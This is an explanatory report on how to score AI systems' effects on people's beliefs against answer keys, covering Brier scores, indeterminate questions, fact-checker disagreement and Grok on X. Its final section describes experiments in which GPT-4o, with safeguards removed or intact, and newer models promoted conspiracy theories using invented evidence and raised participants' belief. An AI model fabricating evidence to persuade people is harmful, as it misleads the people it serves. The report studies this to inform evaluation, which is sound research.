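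Real errors probably fall between these extremes. In this example, the reported gain is too high whenever the key contains more than half of the AI's errors. Overlap is likely if the key's writer consulted the same encyclopedia articles that the AI learned from, or asked a similar AI for the answers. Shared errors are also harder to notice. If the AI and the key agree almost everywhere, an evaluator may conclude that both are accurate, and a second checker who uses the same sources will confirm the errors. When errors are independent, the AI and the key disagree more often, which gives the evaluator a reason to recheck those statements.

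Errors in the answer key also affect the Brier score. If the key is wrong about one statement in ten, a person who is certain of every true answer has an average Brier score of 0.10. If an AI lowered her credence in each true answer to 0.90, her average would improve to 0.09, even though her beliefs had moved away from the truth.

### Scoring without a fact of the matter

In all of these cases, the answer key is wrong because some other answer is right. If there is no fact of the matter about whether the Seattle strike was a failure, correcting the key won't help. An evaluator who still wants a score could give the statement a truth value of ½, give it none, or accept both answers.

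Assigning a truth value of ½ makes it possible to compute a score. The reader's Brier score worsens from 0.01 to 0.04, because her credence was 0.10 away from ½ before the conversation and 0.20 away afterwards. But this treats 0.50 as the correct credence, so an AI would score best by moving everyone to 0.50, including historians who had reached a considered view after years of studying the strike. That seems right only if people ought to have a credence of 0.50 when a question has no answer, which philosophers dispute.

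If the statement has no truth value, the Brier score can't be calculated, because there is nothing to subtract from the credence. Entering zero for the change in score would wrongly record her accuracy as unchanged and pull the study's average toward zero. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) studied how language models revise their own stated beliefs while reasoning. It used the Brier score to measure accuracy where correct answers were available, as with forecasts of events, but it also studied value-laden questions from a Reddit forum, for which it had no correct answers.

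If both answers are acceptable, the reader's Brier score falls by 0.27 measured against "true" and rises by 0.33 measured against "false". Her credence of 0.70 is better than 0.40 by the first standard and worse by the second, so the two have no overall ranking. Averaging the two results with equal weights gives a loss of 0.03, the same as with a truth value of ½, because the average of the Brier scores for "true" and "false" always equals the squared distance from ½ plus a constant. Someone who averages is therefore treating ½ as the correct answer, perhaps without noticing.

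### What credence should someone have?

Philosophers who have worked on the problem disagree about what a well-informed person ought to believe about a statement that is neither determinately true nor determinately false. If evaluators knew the answer, they could measure how far people's beliefs are from it. In *Nonclassical minds*, Williams starts from the idea that beliefs aim at truth, so people who revise their view of truth may have to revise their view of belief too.

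In *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*, Field proposes a low credence in both the statement and its negation. He treats a person's credence in a statement as, in effect, the probability she gives to its being determinately true. Suppose a historian is 80% confident that there is no fact of the matter about whether the Seattle strike failed, and splits the other 20% equally between "it determinately failed" and "it determinately did not". Her credence is then 0.10 in "the strike failed" and 0.10 in "the strike did not fail". These add up to 0.20, and the remaining 0.80 is her confidence that the question has no answer.

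By contrast, a reader who simply has no idea whether Richard III killed the princes might give both answers 0.50, because she is sure that one of them is true. Field's account thus gives a way to express the thought that some questions are misguided even to speculate about. It also makes the usual experiment hard to interpret, since an experimenter who sees only the historian's first rating, 0.10, would assume that she was 90% confident that the strike had not failed. If participants rated the statement and its negation separately, a pair such as 0.10 and 0.10 would reveal the difference, although some people might give such a pair just by using the sliders carelessly.

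The main objection to low credences in both a statement and its negation comes from work on accuracy. Joyce, in *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*, argues that credences that break the laws of probability are always less accurate than they could have been. Those laws require credences in a statement and its negation to add up to 1, and the historian's are 0.10 and 0.10. If either the statement or its negation is true, the historian's combined Brier score is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, whichever one it is. Someone with credences of 0.50 and 0.50 would score 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 in both cases, which is lower and so better.

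This argument assumes that either the statement or its negation is true and the other is false. In *Gradational accuracy and nonclassical semantics* (2012), Williams generalises it to other kinds of truth value and concludes that rational credences should be weighted averages of the possible truth values. If an indeterminate statement and its negation both have a truth value of 0, the historian's combined score is 0.02, and the person with 0.50 and 0.50 still scores 0.50. If both have a truth value of ½, the historian scores 0.32 and the other person scores 0. An evaluator therefore cannot use the argument from accuracy to determine which credence is right until someone has decided how to assign truth values to indeterminate statements.

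Paying people for accuracy could make the problem worse. Norton points out that the Brier rule can reward people for misreporting their credences if those credences do not obey the laws of probability. The historian has a credence of 0.10 in each of "failed" and "did not fail". If she uses these equal weights to calculate her expected score, she will do best by reporting 0.50, so a bonus would encourage her to hide the attitude the experimenter needed to see.

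A short argument in Santorio and Williams's *Indeterminacy and Triviality* leads to an even more extreme position than the historian's. It starts from the plausible principle that anyone who is certain of a statement should also be certain that it is determinately true. So if a person learned that the strike had failed, she would become certain that it had determinately failed. But if learning one thing would make her certain of another, she must already consider the second at least as likely as the first. So she must consider "the strike determinately failed" at least as likely as "the strike failed". If she is sure that there is no fact of the matter, her credence in "the strike determinately failed" is 0, so her credence in "the strike failed" must also be 0.

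Santorio and Williams do not accept this conclusion. Some philosophers think the future is indeterminate, but they can still be fairly confident of catching a train this afternoon. So the argument must be wrong somewhere, at least for such cases, though Santorio and Williams leave open where. One possibility is that people do not learn indeterminate statements the way standard probability theory assumes.

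Other views rule out the midpoint without implying that 0 is right. In *Classicism and Indeterminacy*, Williams (2011) develops a theory on which an indeterminate statement is either true or false, but it is indeterminate which. The language can be made precise in several admissible ways, which he calls sharpenings. On one sharpening of "failure" the Seattle strike failed, and on another it did not. A person who knows all the facts about the strike should have a credence of 1 on the first sharpening and 0 on the second, so 0.50 is wrong on both.

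This is surprising because hedging is often sensible when people are uncertain. Williams describes a case where ten miners are all in one of two shafts, and a flood is coming. A rescuer who blocks the right shaft saves everyone, one who blocks the wrong shaft kills everyone, and one who does nothing loses a single miner. If she doesn't know where the miners are, she should do nothing, even though this is not the best action in either case. On the theory Williams describes, the same reasoning fails for indeterminacy, because an option that is not the best on any sharpening is definitely wrong. So a credence of 0.50 would be reasonable for someone who knows nothing about Richard III's guilt, but not for someone who knows everything about the Seattle strike.

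If one historian is confident that the strike failed and another is confident that it did not, the theory does not determine which of them is right. Williams calls both beliefs "weakly permissible", meaning that a neutral observer, who takes no side on indeterminate questions, cannot call either one wrong. An evaluator who wants to be neutral in this sense could not penalise an AI for moving someone from one belief to the other.

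In *Paradox and Belief*, Caie (2011) argues against both rejecting and accepting indeterminate statements. His argument uses a perfectly self-aware reasoner, Alpha, and a statement that amounts to "Alpha does not believe that this statement is true". The statement is false if Alpha believes it and true if Alpha does not, and Alpha can see this, so in the second case Alpha ought to believe it. Anyone willing to give up the law of excluded middle can escape this paradox by holding that it is indeterminate whether Alpha believes the statement. The statement is then indeterminate too, and Alpha knows this. If being rational meant rejecting all indeterminate statements, Alpha would definitely not believe this one, and the paradox would return. Caie concludes that when people ought to regard a statement as indeterminate, it should be indeterminate whether they believe it.

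The argument is aimed at people who already reject classical logic because of such paradoxes, and Alpha's case is very different from that of a reader of labour history. It is also unclear what behaviour would be characteristic of indeterminate belief, a question Williams raises about a similar view held by Barnett. An experiment could not detect such a belief, because a participant has to leave the slider at a definite point.

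Even after an evaluator has established that a question has no answer, the right target is therefore still disputed. Some people defend 0, some ½, some a choice between 0 and 1, and some no numerical target at all. Scoring the Seattle reader's 0.70 against any of these would mean taking a side in that dispute.

### Accepting more than one answer

A more modest approach rules out bad answers without trying to identify the best one. The evaluator draws up a set of acceptable answers, and a person loses points only if she moves out of it. If the evaluator accepts any credence from 0.30 to 0.80 in the Seattle statement, the reader's move from 0.40 to 0.70 is not penalized. If she had moved to 0.95, she would have received a penalty for ending 0.15 outside the set.

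It isn't obvious how an evaluator would choose limits such as 0.30 and 0.80. If "failed" and "did not fail" are both fully acceptable, the set should also include 0 and 1, and if the credences between them are acceptable too, nobody can ever move outside the set. A set is more useful when people answer in more detail than a rating allows. An evaluator could accept both that the strike failed as a wage dispute and that it succeeded as a demonstration of what workers could organise, but reject the claim that it succeeded because the shipyard workers won their raise, since they did not win it.

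Scoring against a set of acceptable answers avoids the arbitrary choice of a single answer, but the score gives much less information. It can show that an AI led people to an indefensible answer, but not that one acceptable answer is better than another. If a popular chatbot moved a million readers from "it succeeded" to "it failed", using only acceptable reasons, the total penalty would be zero. Nobody would notice the shift unless the evaluator reported it separately. The score is also not strictly proper, because everyone whose answer lies inside the set gets the same score, whether or not they report their exact opinion.

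### Who draws the set

AI researchers face a version of this problem when they use one language model to grade another's output. They usually test whether the grading model, or judge, is reliable by comparing its ratings with human ones. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) examined what happens when more than one rating is reasonable, which they call rating indeterminacy. Unlike ordinary disagreement, it can occur with a single rater, who may think that "toxic" and "not toxic" are both correct for the same comment, depending on how she reads the instructions. The term is broader than "no fact of the matter" because more context or a better definition would settle some of these cases.

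Most rating tasks are forced-choice, so people must pick one option. Where a task leaves room for several ratings, Guerdan and colleagues recommend asking people to mark every option they consider reasonable, which gives a "response set". They prove that in such a task nobody can recover the response sets from forced choices alone. Suppose half the raters choose "toxic" and half choose "not toxic". Each rater might think only the option they chose is reasonable, or they might all think both are reasonable and pick one at random. The forced choices would be the same either way, even though the raters disagree in the first case and agree in the second.

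The researchers tested the practical consequences on 11 rating tasks with eight commercial language models as judges. The usual forced-choice comparisons sometimes selected judges that performed up to 30% worse than those selected with response sets. On a task about toxic comments, forced choice ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet first and Mistral Small seventh out of eight, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 30% less consistent with human decisions than Mistral Small.

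The existing datasets contained only the humans' forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues had to construct the human response sets. They assumed a range of probabilities, based on how the language models behaved, that a person who had picked the negative option would also have accepted the positive one. The experiments therefore show how badly forced choice can mislead under plausible assumptions, but not how often it misled anyone about these human raters.

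The same method could supply a set of acceptable answers about the Seattle strike. An evaluator could ask a hundred historians to mark every answer they find reasonable, and might find that 85 accept "it failed" and 60 accept "it did not fail". These shares add up to more than 100%, whereas Field's credences in the two answers add up to less than 1. Both are possible because a historian may find an answer reasonable while having little credence that it is determinately true. Guerdan and colleagues designed the method only for separate options, so it could not by itself justify limits such as 0.30 and 0.80 on a continuous slider.

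Someone still has to decide how many historians must consider an answer reasonable for it to be included in the set. If the threshold is half, both answers qualify, but if it is 70%, only "it failed" does, and the evaluator is back to a key with one answer. If an AI persuaded a reader that the strike did not fail, the reader would count as unharmed under the first threshold and worse off under the second. The choice of experts matters just as much, because labour historians and business historians might mark different answers as reasonable.

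Guerdan and colleagues leave such decisions to whoever will use the judge. A company that moderates online comments may decide to remove any comment that is toxic on at least one reasonable interpretation, while another user of the judge may prefer to keep such comments. This makes sense for a content filter, since the right treatment of doubtful cases depends on what the filter is for. It is less satisfactory when the score is used to claim publicly that an AI does not damage people's beliefs. The company that built the AI may then be the one using the score, and it could define the set so broadly that its product hardly ever moved anyone out of it.

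Fixing the set before the experiment and having people outside the company choose it would prevent the most obvious abuse. Publishing the share of experts behind each answer would let anyone apply a stricter or looser rule. But independent evaluators could still share the AI's errors. If they asked a language model to list the reasonable answers about the strike, it would probably omit the same interpretations that a similar model omits when it talks to readers. If the AI had talked a reader out of one of those interpretations, the reader would then appear to have moved from an unacceptable answer to an acceptable one.

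## How to decide whether a question can have an answer key

Before scoring accuracy, evaluators have to decide for each question whether it can have a defensible answer key. They can check whether the wording combines several questions, whether someone who knew every physical fact could answer without a judgement call, whether informed people converge when they see the same evidence, and whether the answer is stable over time. Once they have a key, they need to check that it is independent of the AI's sources. Any of these tests can mislead, so evaluators need to understand what a pass or a failure means.

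### Separating bundled questions

It makes sense to check first whether a statement bundles several claims, because a bundled statement can fail the other tests even when each claim in it has an answer. *The Epistemology of Fact Checking* (Uscinski and Butler, 2013) criticises fact-checkers for treating a statement that contains several facts as a single fact.

*“Fact-checking” fact checkers* (Lee, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of the effect. The American fact-checkers Snopes and PolitiFact both examined a claim that members of Congress had given themselves a 21% pay raise. They agreed that salaries had not changed since 2009. Snopes rated the claim False, but PolitiFact rated it Mostly False because a 2022 spending bill had increased the budgets for lawmakers' offices. The ratings differ only because the claim leaves open how much the office budgets should count. An evaluator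 who asked about salaries and office budgets separately would have an undisputed answer to each question.

Evaluators can find a bundle by writing out each claim a statement makes and asking whether a reasonable person could accept one and reject another. The philosopher Eric Winsberg warns about a larger version of this problem in *Misinformation Mistakes*, where he objects to treating whole sets of claims as an all-or-nothing package when the evidence for them varies, and to mixing moral concerns with factual ones. For example, "The government handled the pandemic well" combines claims about the number of deaths, what officials knew at the time, and how much freedom people should give up to save lives.

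### The clairvoyance test

The decision analyst Ronald Howard proposed a test for whether a question is clear enough to have a probability. In *Decision Analysis: Practice and Promise* (1988), he imagines a clairvoyant who knows every physical fact, including future ones, but makes no judgements on anyone's behalf. A question passes if she could answer it without asking what it means.

"Will AI tutors be common in English schools by 2030?" is too vague to have an answer key, because someone checking the answer would have to ask what counts as an AI tutor and how many schools make it common. "Will at least half of England's state secondary schools pay for a chatbot licence in 2030?" is much closer to being specific enough. An evaluator can keep rewording a question until nothing in it needs clarifying.

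Rewording a question may also change its subject. "The Seattle strikers went back to work without winning higher pay for shipyard workers" passes the test, but a historian who denies that the strike failed can still agree with it. Evaluators can guard against this by asking people on both sides whether the answer to the new question would settle their dispute. If it would not, the evaluators still have no answer key for the original question.

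A question can pass the test and still have no usable answer key. The clairvoyant knows whether Richard III killed the princes, but nobody can ask her. If a question fails, any key would rest on someone's judgement, which the evaluators would have to defend. The question may still have a right answer, because the test gives the clairvoyant only physical facts, and Dworkin would say that legal and moral questions can have right answers that take judgement to find.

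The clairvoyant knows everything that happened, but the answer to a causal question also depends on what would have happened otherwise. One solution is to describe an experiment that would answer the question and assume she knows what the result would be, even if nobody ever runs it.

### Whether informed people converge

Two historians who disagree about whether the shipyard workers won a raise will probably agree once they look at the payroll records together. But they could share every document about the strike and still disagree about whether it was a failure. Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018) studied this difference in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* by having crowd workers, who label data online for pay, discuss cases they had labelled differently. Whether discussion resolved a case depended on how much the crowd workers disagreed at first and why, and on how much and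 how well they discussed it. So continued disagreement after a brief exchange is only weak evidence that a question has no answer.

Letting people argue over several turns instead of a single round can make a large difference. In *Cicero* (2018), this raised individual crowd workers' accuracy on a word-association task from 66.7% to 98.8%. The experimenters had an answer key, so they could see that workers were moving toward the correct answers and not just toward each other. Evaluators can't check this when they are using convergence to find out whether a key is possible.

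People can also reach agreement by adopting a rule. *Judgment Sieve* (2023) separates cases where the item itself is ambiguous from cases where people disagree. Participants discuss the disagreements, then write a guideline for resolving similar ones in future. This is a sensible way to get consistent labels, but consistency is not evidence that the guideline is correct. If historians agreed to call any strike that wins no raise a failure, they would agree about Seattle because they had decided how to use the word "failure".

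Evaluators can partly separate these explanations by running several groups that do not communicate. If nine out of ten groups settle on the same answer and can point to the evidence that changed their minds, the evidence probably caused the agreement. If the groups split evenly between two answers, discussion has produced agreement within each group without showing which answer is right. Evaluators should also ask whether the people who still disagree have missed something, which is a practical substitute for Wright's idea of cognitive command.

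### Stability and independence

Answers change for different reasons, and only some of those reasons count against using an answer key. The answer to "Who is the prime minister?" changes when someone new takes office, so the question needs a date. The number of known moons of Saturn rises as astronomers find more, which means the key needs updating but doesn't suggest that the number of moons is a matter of interpretation. In 2006, the number of planets fell from nine to eight because astronomers changed the definition of "planet". Such a change shows that the answer depended on how a word was defined, and evaluators should include the definition in the question.

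Fact-checkers' ratings can shift in this last way without anyone announcing a new definition. Poynter (2017), an American journalism institute, describes assigning a rating as "an editorial, not a scientific, method" and notes that editors' judgement may change gradually. An evaluator could test for this by asking fact-checkers to rate some of their old cases again without seeing the original ratings.

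Independence is a property of the answer key, not the question. If the key and the AI share an error, a person who adopts that error from the AI is scored as having improved. Shared errors can easily arise on the social network X, where users ask its chatbot Grok whether posts are true. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) examines a year of replies in which Grok mentioned Factnameh, a professional fact-checking organisation. An evaluator who took the key from Factnameh would mark Grok correct for repeating Factnameh's verdicts, including any that were wrong.

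Even an answer key written by a crowd may depend on AI. X's Community Notes are corrections that users write and vote on, but AI systems have also written some since September 2025. The Columbia Journalism Review reported that eight such accounts wrote between 5% and 10% of the notes visible each day. According to the news site Indicator, AI writers' share of the notes rated "helpful" rose from 11% in December to about 18% in early January. People still vote on these notes, which offers some protection, but they may miss errors that sound plausible.

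Evaluators can make an answer key more independent of the AI by working from original records and writing the key before they see the AI's answers. Complete independence is rarely possible, because language models learn from much of the published record. Independence matters most when a source shared by the key and the AI is likely to be wrong.

### Eight questions put through the procedure

| Kind of question | Example | Can it have a key? |
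|---|---|---|
| Measured quantity | Was US unemployment below 4% in 2019? | Yes |
| Forecast | Will there be fewer than 400 active fact-checking projects at the end of 2027? | Yes, but only later |
| Disputed cause | Did Grok's arrival on X reduce participation in Community Notes? | Not on present evidence |
| Effect of a policy | Did Medicaid reduce depression in Oregon? | Yes, if worded narrowly |
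| Desirability of a policy | Should every US state expand Medicaid? | No |
| Legal reading | Is a fish a "tangible object" under US law on destroying evidence? | Only for what the court decided |
| Meaning of a novel | Is *Frankenstein* a warning against scientific ambition? | No, though some readings are wrong |
| Historical significance | Was the Seattle General Strike a turning point for American labour? | Only for some of its parts |

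The unemployment question is nearly ready for an answer key. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counts people as unemployed if they have no job, are available for work and have recently looked for it. By that measure, the unemployment rate averaged 3.7% in 2019. Some economists prefer a wider measure that includes people who have given up looking, so the question should specify the measure.

The forecast needs a named source, because people could count fact-checking projects differently. Duke Reporters' Lab (2026) counted 437 active projects on 1 June 2026, down from 441 at the end of 2025. The lab regularly revises its past totals when it discovers projects it had missed, so the clairvoyant would ask which edition of the count to use. Once the question specifies the edition, evaluators can record people's credences now and score them when the lab publishes the number.

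There is some evidence that Grok reduced participation in Community Notes. Indicator reports that Zhou and Hou used the three months before Grok's introduction to project what participation would have been without it. In the three months afterwards, requests, contributors, notes and ratings all declined. *@Grok Is This True?*, by Renault, Mosleh and Rand, also reports a substantial fall in proposed notes but does not claim that Grok caused it. Something else may have driven people away at the same time. An experiment that gave Grok to some users and not others could have shown whether Grok caused the decline, so evaluators should classify the question as unresolved, not as interpretive.

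The question about Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes, has a better key because Oregon allocated places by lottery in 2008. *The Oregon Experiment* (Baicker, Taubman and colleagues, 2013) found that coverage lowered the share of people who screened positive for depression by about nine percentage points but had no significant effect on high blood pressure. The question "Did Medicaid work?" would combine these results. The key applies only to people like those who entered the lottery, and the effect might be different in another state.

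Two people could accept all of these results and still disagree about whether states should expand Medicaid. They may differ over what richer citizens owe poorer ones, or over what else the money could buy. The clairvoyant can tell them what an expansion would do, but they would have to decide for themselves how much each effect matters.

The legal question comes from *Yates v. United States* (2015), in which a fisherman had been convicted for having undersized fish thrown overboard after an officer measured them and ordered him to keep them. The Supreme Court ruled five to four that a fish was not a "tangible object" under the statute. Anyone can look up the ruling, but nine experienced judges with the same text and arguments disagreed about the best reading. An evaluator could use the ruling as the answer key, as long as the question asks what the law now is according to the Court. Lawyers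 who think the Court was wrong could accept that key without changing their minds about the statute.

For *Frankenstein*, the clairvoyant would know everything Mary Shelley had in mind, which would settle what she intended, if she intended anything definite. But a reader who sees the book as mainly about a father who abandons his child could agree about Shelley's intentions without changing her own interpretation. Evaluators can still reject an interpretation that depends on Victor Frankenstein raising his creature lovingly, because he flees from it.

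Asking whether the Seattle strike was a "turning point" for American unions combines three questions: whether unions lost strength afterward, whether the strike contributed to that loss, and whether the change was important enough to deserve the name. Historians can answer the first from records and gather evidence on the second, but the third still has no answer key.

### Where keys come from

Official records are a good source for things governments count or decide. They fail when the official definition differs from the one people have in mind, and when a government has a reason to misreport. In *Fact-checking in the multipolar AI order*, Asmolov (2026) describes a Russian state-sponsored project that had users collect news reports contradicting official accounts of COVID-19, including casualty figures. A key based on official figures would mark such reports false even where they were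 right.

Experiments provide the best answer keys for causal claims, but only for the people and conditions studied. If nobody has repeated an experiment, its result may be due to chance.

Later events provide unusually independent keys, because neither the AI nor the key's writer could have read the answer in advance. But a single event is weak evidence of whether a credence was reasonable. A forecaster who gives rain a credence of 0.70 should expect three in ten such days to be dry, so evaluators need many forecasts to tell good ones from lucky ones. They also have to wait until the outcome is known before scoring a prediction. Uscinski and Butler criticise fact-checkers for rating predictions as accurate or inaccurate before then.

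Expert consensus can provide an answer key for many questions that no single record or experiment can settle. It is strongest when experts have reached the same conclusion from different kinds of evidence. It is weaker when they have all relied on one study, or when only people who agree with the conclusion are counted as experts.

Fact-checkers deal with current political claims that few other sources cover, so evaluators often use their verdicts. But fact-checkers choose which claims to check, and they mostly choose false ones. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) found that only 8% of about 116,000 verdicts from 39 organisations were "true". The paper also examined posts on X that users had asked Grok to verify. Of the posts that Grok judged either true or false, it judged 51.4% true. Grok is sometimes wrong, but its verdicts suggest that people doubt many true claims that fact-checkers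 never confirm.

This selection can make a bad AI look good. Suppose people start with a credence of 0.50 in every claim, and an AI makes them generally suspicious, lowering every credence to 0.30. If 8% of the claims in the key are true, the average Brier score improves from 0.25 to 0.12. If half are true, it worsens to 0.29. An evaluator who uses fact-checkers' verdicts should therefore add true claims from elsewhere, or report results for true and false claims separately.

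Governments can also run their own fact-checking organisations. Asmolov describes "War on Fakes", a Russian state-backed project that uses the language of fact-checking to endorse official accounts and dismiss opposing ones. The supply of fact-checks may be shrinking. Duke Reporters' Lab found that more than 30 projects stopped posting in 2025 and only 10 started. The Washington Post also ended its Fact Checker column that year.

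### How often fact-checkers agree

Lee and colleagues compared 11,639 articles from Snopes with 10,710 from PolitiFact and found 749 Snopes claims that PolitiFact had also examined. The two organisations gave identical ratings to 69.6% of them. In 98 of the 228 cases where the ratings differed, the organisations used different rating scales. In 59, they focused on different aspects of the claim, as with the congressional pay raise, and in 57 the claims were similar but not identical. Nearly all the rest differed because the organisations checked the claims at different times, and only one case was a real contradiction.

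This result is reassuring about claims that two organisations both considered worth checking, but these made up only 6.4% of Snopes's articles. Lim (2018), in *Checking how fact-checkers check*, compared PolitiFact with The Washington Post's Fact Checker and found that only about one statement in ten had been checked by both. They agreed fairly well on outright falsehoods and obvious truths, but much less on statements rated around "Half True" or "Mostly False". Lim suggests that politicians are sometimes deliberately ambiguous, which makes such statements hard to rate.

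Agreement is lower still when professional fact-checkers rate the same posts from X. Renault, Mosleh and Rand studied Grok and Perplexity, another AI tool that answers such requests. In an earlier version of their study, they reported that human fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time on a sample of 100 posts. The Grok bot agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and the Perplexity bot 57.7%. According to Wack and Warren, a newer version from September 2026 uses 188 posts and three hired fact-checkers. In that version, agreement was 59.3% among the fact-checkers and 57.9% between Grok 3 and a fact-checker.

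These figures limit how accurate an answer key from a single fact-checker can be. If every post has exactly one correct rating, at least one of two fact-checkers who disagree must be wrong. The fact-checkers disagreed in 40.7% of comparisons, so on that assumption their ratings were wrong at least 20% of the time on average. The share could be higher, because people can also agree on a wrong rating. Grok's similar level of agreement therefore does not show that it is as accurate as a fact-checker.

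Some of these disagreements are probably mild. Renault and colleagues found that the two bots agreed on 52.6% of the posts both had rated, but that one rated a post true and the other rated it false in only 13.6% of cases. Wack and Warren found a similar pattern when two people classified Grok's replies as true, false, mixed or declined. They agreed on 84% of 100 replies, but on 99% of the 72 that both had classified as true or false. Evaluators could therefore get a more reliable key by keeping only the claims that several fact-checkers independently rate true or false. However, they would learn little from the resulting score about ambiguous claims, where an AI might have more room to mislead people.

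### Keying too much or too little

An evaluator who gives an interpretive question an answer key imposes a view on everyone who takes part. In *The importance of epistemology for the study of misinformation*, Uscinski, Littrell and Klofstad (2024) argue that misinformation researchers often do this. They say the field has no reliable way to determine what is true, so researchers rely on their own judgement or someone else's. When a study finds that a trait predicts belief in misinformation, the trait may therefore only predict belief in ideas the researchers dislike. Relying on scientists or fact-checkers does not solve this, because someone has to choose which ones to trust, and they may agree because they share a bias.

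The concern is more serious if a company uses the score to train a chatbot. If an evaluator decided that the Seattle strike was a failure, the company could end up promoting this interpretation to everyone who asked about the strike, and the score would rise as though people's beliefs had become more accurate.

Uscinski and colleagues suggest that researchers could set questions of truth aside, or use descriptions they can support, such as "disputed by fact-checkers". Such descriptions would help researchers report many results more honestly. But setting truth aside for every question would go too far. People can believe an unambiguously false statement, though Uscinski and colleagues claim nobody would. For example, they may misremember which city hosted the Olympics. All answer keys are fallible, but some are much less fallible than others, as Lim's results for obvious truths and falsehoods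 suggest.

The opposite mistake is to treat a factual question as interpretive, which creates false balance by giving a poorly supported answer the same standing as a well-supported one. For example, *Balance as Bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004) found that just over half of a sample of articles in leading American newspapers gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to global warming and the view that it was entirely natural. If an AI persuaded people that recent warming was natural, an evaluator who treated the question as interpretive would record a change in belief but no loss of accuracy.

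Exempting every contested question would also reward people for creating controversy. A coal company could fund enough public dissent to make evaluators withdraw the answer key. The convergence test guards against this because it counts only disagreement among informed people who have seen the same evidence.

"Human activity has caused most of the warming since 1950" does well on that test. Climate scientists have reached this conclusion from several kinds of evidence. For example, the lower atmosphere has warmed while the stratosphere has cooled, which greenhouse gases would cause but a brighter sun would not. The conclusion has become firmer over several decades. "Governments should ban coal" has no comparable answer key, because it also depends on how people weigh costs, risks and obligations to future generations. An evaluator who bundles the two statements may treat the cause of warming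 as a matter of opinion because the policy is disputed, or treat the policy as a matter of fact because the cause is known.

Asmolov proposes that AI systems present competing interpretations instead of acting as judges of truth, but he insists that some claims are still better supported than others. This approach suits the debate about banning coal. It would mislead people about the cause of recent warming unless the AI also made clear how unequal the evidence is.

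Which of the two mistakes is worse depends partly on whether evaluators can undo it. If they withhold a score but keep the ratings, they can calculate it later, but if they wrongly publish one, a company may train a chatbot on it before they can withdraw it. This is a reason to withhold a score when the tests give mixed results, but not when the question is what causes global warming, where the evidence is strong and a delay would hide real harm. Evaluators can also report the overall result with and without the doubtful questions. If an AI seems to improve accuracy only when those questions are included, readers will know that the finding depends on how the evaluators sorted them.

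## Experiments that score belief change against an answer key

Researchers have scored AI's influence on beliefs against answer keys that vary widely in quality, from physics answers that anyone can check to political statements that informed people could reasonably dispute. A study with errors in its key can still show that an AI changed people's beliefs, but a finding that true claims persuade better than false ones may not hold.

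*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, reported an influential early experiment. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it, and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo tried to rebut that evidence. According to Carnegie Mellon University, belief in the theories fell by 20% on average, four to five times more than the team had expected, and participants were nearly as sceptical two months later.

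The AI in that experiment argued only against the conspiracy theories, so the result could not show whether it succeeded because it was right or because it was good at arguing. According to MIT Sloan, the researchers warned that the same technology might persuade people to believe in conspiracies.

### Arguing for and against the same theories

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility in four experiments with 3,996 American adults. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and only people who rated it between 25 and 75 out of 100 could continue. The researchers randomly assigned the AI to argue for or against the theory. Debunking theories to believers and promoting them to sceptics would have made it impossible to separate the effect of the arguments from the differences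 between the two groups.

The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o whose safeguards the researchers had removed, and the prompt allowed it to invent evidence. Belief started at 55 on average. It rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when the AI argued against it, but the sizes of these changes were not statistically different. The second experiment used ordinary GPT-4o with the same permission to invent evidence, and belief changed by similar amounts, rising by 11.9 points and falling by 12.9. OpenAI's safeguards had little effect, since ordinary GPT-4o tried to promote the theory in 97% of the conversations where it was told to.

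There was no control group, because people who chatted about unrelated subjects in earlier experiments had barely changed their beliefs. This matters little for the claim that AI can both raise and lower belief, but more for the claim that it does so by equal amounts. If ratings would have fallen by one point without any persuasion, the AI in the first experiment raised belief by 14.6 points and lowered it by 11.1, a gap of 3.5 points instead of 1.5.

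To check that the theories were false, Costello and colleagues gave a one-sentence summary of each participant's theory to a language model from the company Perplexity that can search the web. The model rated 91% of the theories below 40 out of 100, which the researchers counted as false, 2% at 60 or above, which they counted as true, and the other 7% in between. Many participants chose familiar theories, such as a faked moon landing, but the topics also included the theory that COVID-19 came from a laboratory, which informed people still disagree about.

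A language model used to check another may make the same errors, but the exact share of false theories makes little difference to the main result. Suppose the 9% of theories that the checker did not rate false were all true, and that the AI moved people as far on those as on the rest. In the first experiment, arguing against the theories would then have moved people toward the truth by 12.1 × (0.91 − 0.09) = 9.9 points on average, and arguing for them would have moved people away from it by 11.2 points. The AI was about as persuasive on one side as on the other, and that finding does not depend on the answer key.

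### Telling the model to be accurate

In the third experiment, the prompt told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The AI still lowered belief by 11.0 points when arguing against the theory, but raised belief by only 4.6 points when arguing for it. The fact-checking model rated 5.9% of GPT-4o's supporting claims false, compared with 22.8% in the second experiment.

Part of the reason is that the AI did not always follow its instructions. In 14.8% of the conversations where it was told to promote the theory, it failed to do so, and often argued against the theory as it set out the facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. When the AI did argue for the theory, its effect was 64% as large as that of ordinary GPT-4o without the instruction. It could still mislead people by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out their context.

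The 4.6 and 11.0 point figures come from randomly assigned groups within one experiment. The comparison with the earlier experiments is weaker because those participants were about eleven years older on average, and Costello and colleagues recruited them separately.

The instruction gave truth an advantage by changing what the AI argued, not by helping participants recognise false claims. The fourth experiment suggests the same about newer models, which were again allowed to invent evidence. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points when promoting the theory and lowered it by 17.1 when debunking it. For xAI's Grok 4, the figures were 20.9 and 18.5. Google's Gemini 3 Pro was better at debunking, raising belief by 16.1 points and lowering it by 25.3. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 lowered belief by 14.0 points even when told to promote the theory, because it tried to do so in only 21.4% of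 conversations and argued against the theory in most of the others.

This kind of advantage depends on the AI being right about what is true. If GPT-4o treated a real conspiracy as false, an instruction to be accurate would make it more likely to talk people out of a true belief. So someone who disputes the answer key can still accept that the instruction weakened promotion, but not that this protected accurate beliefs.

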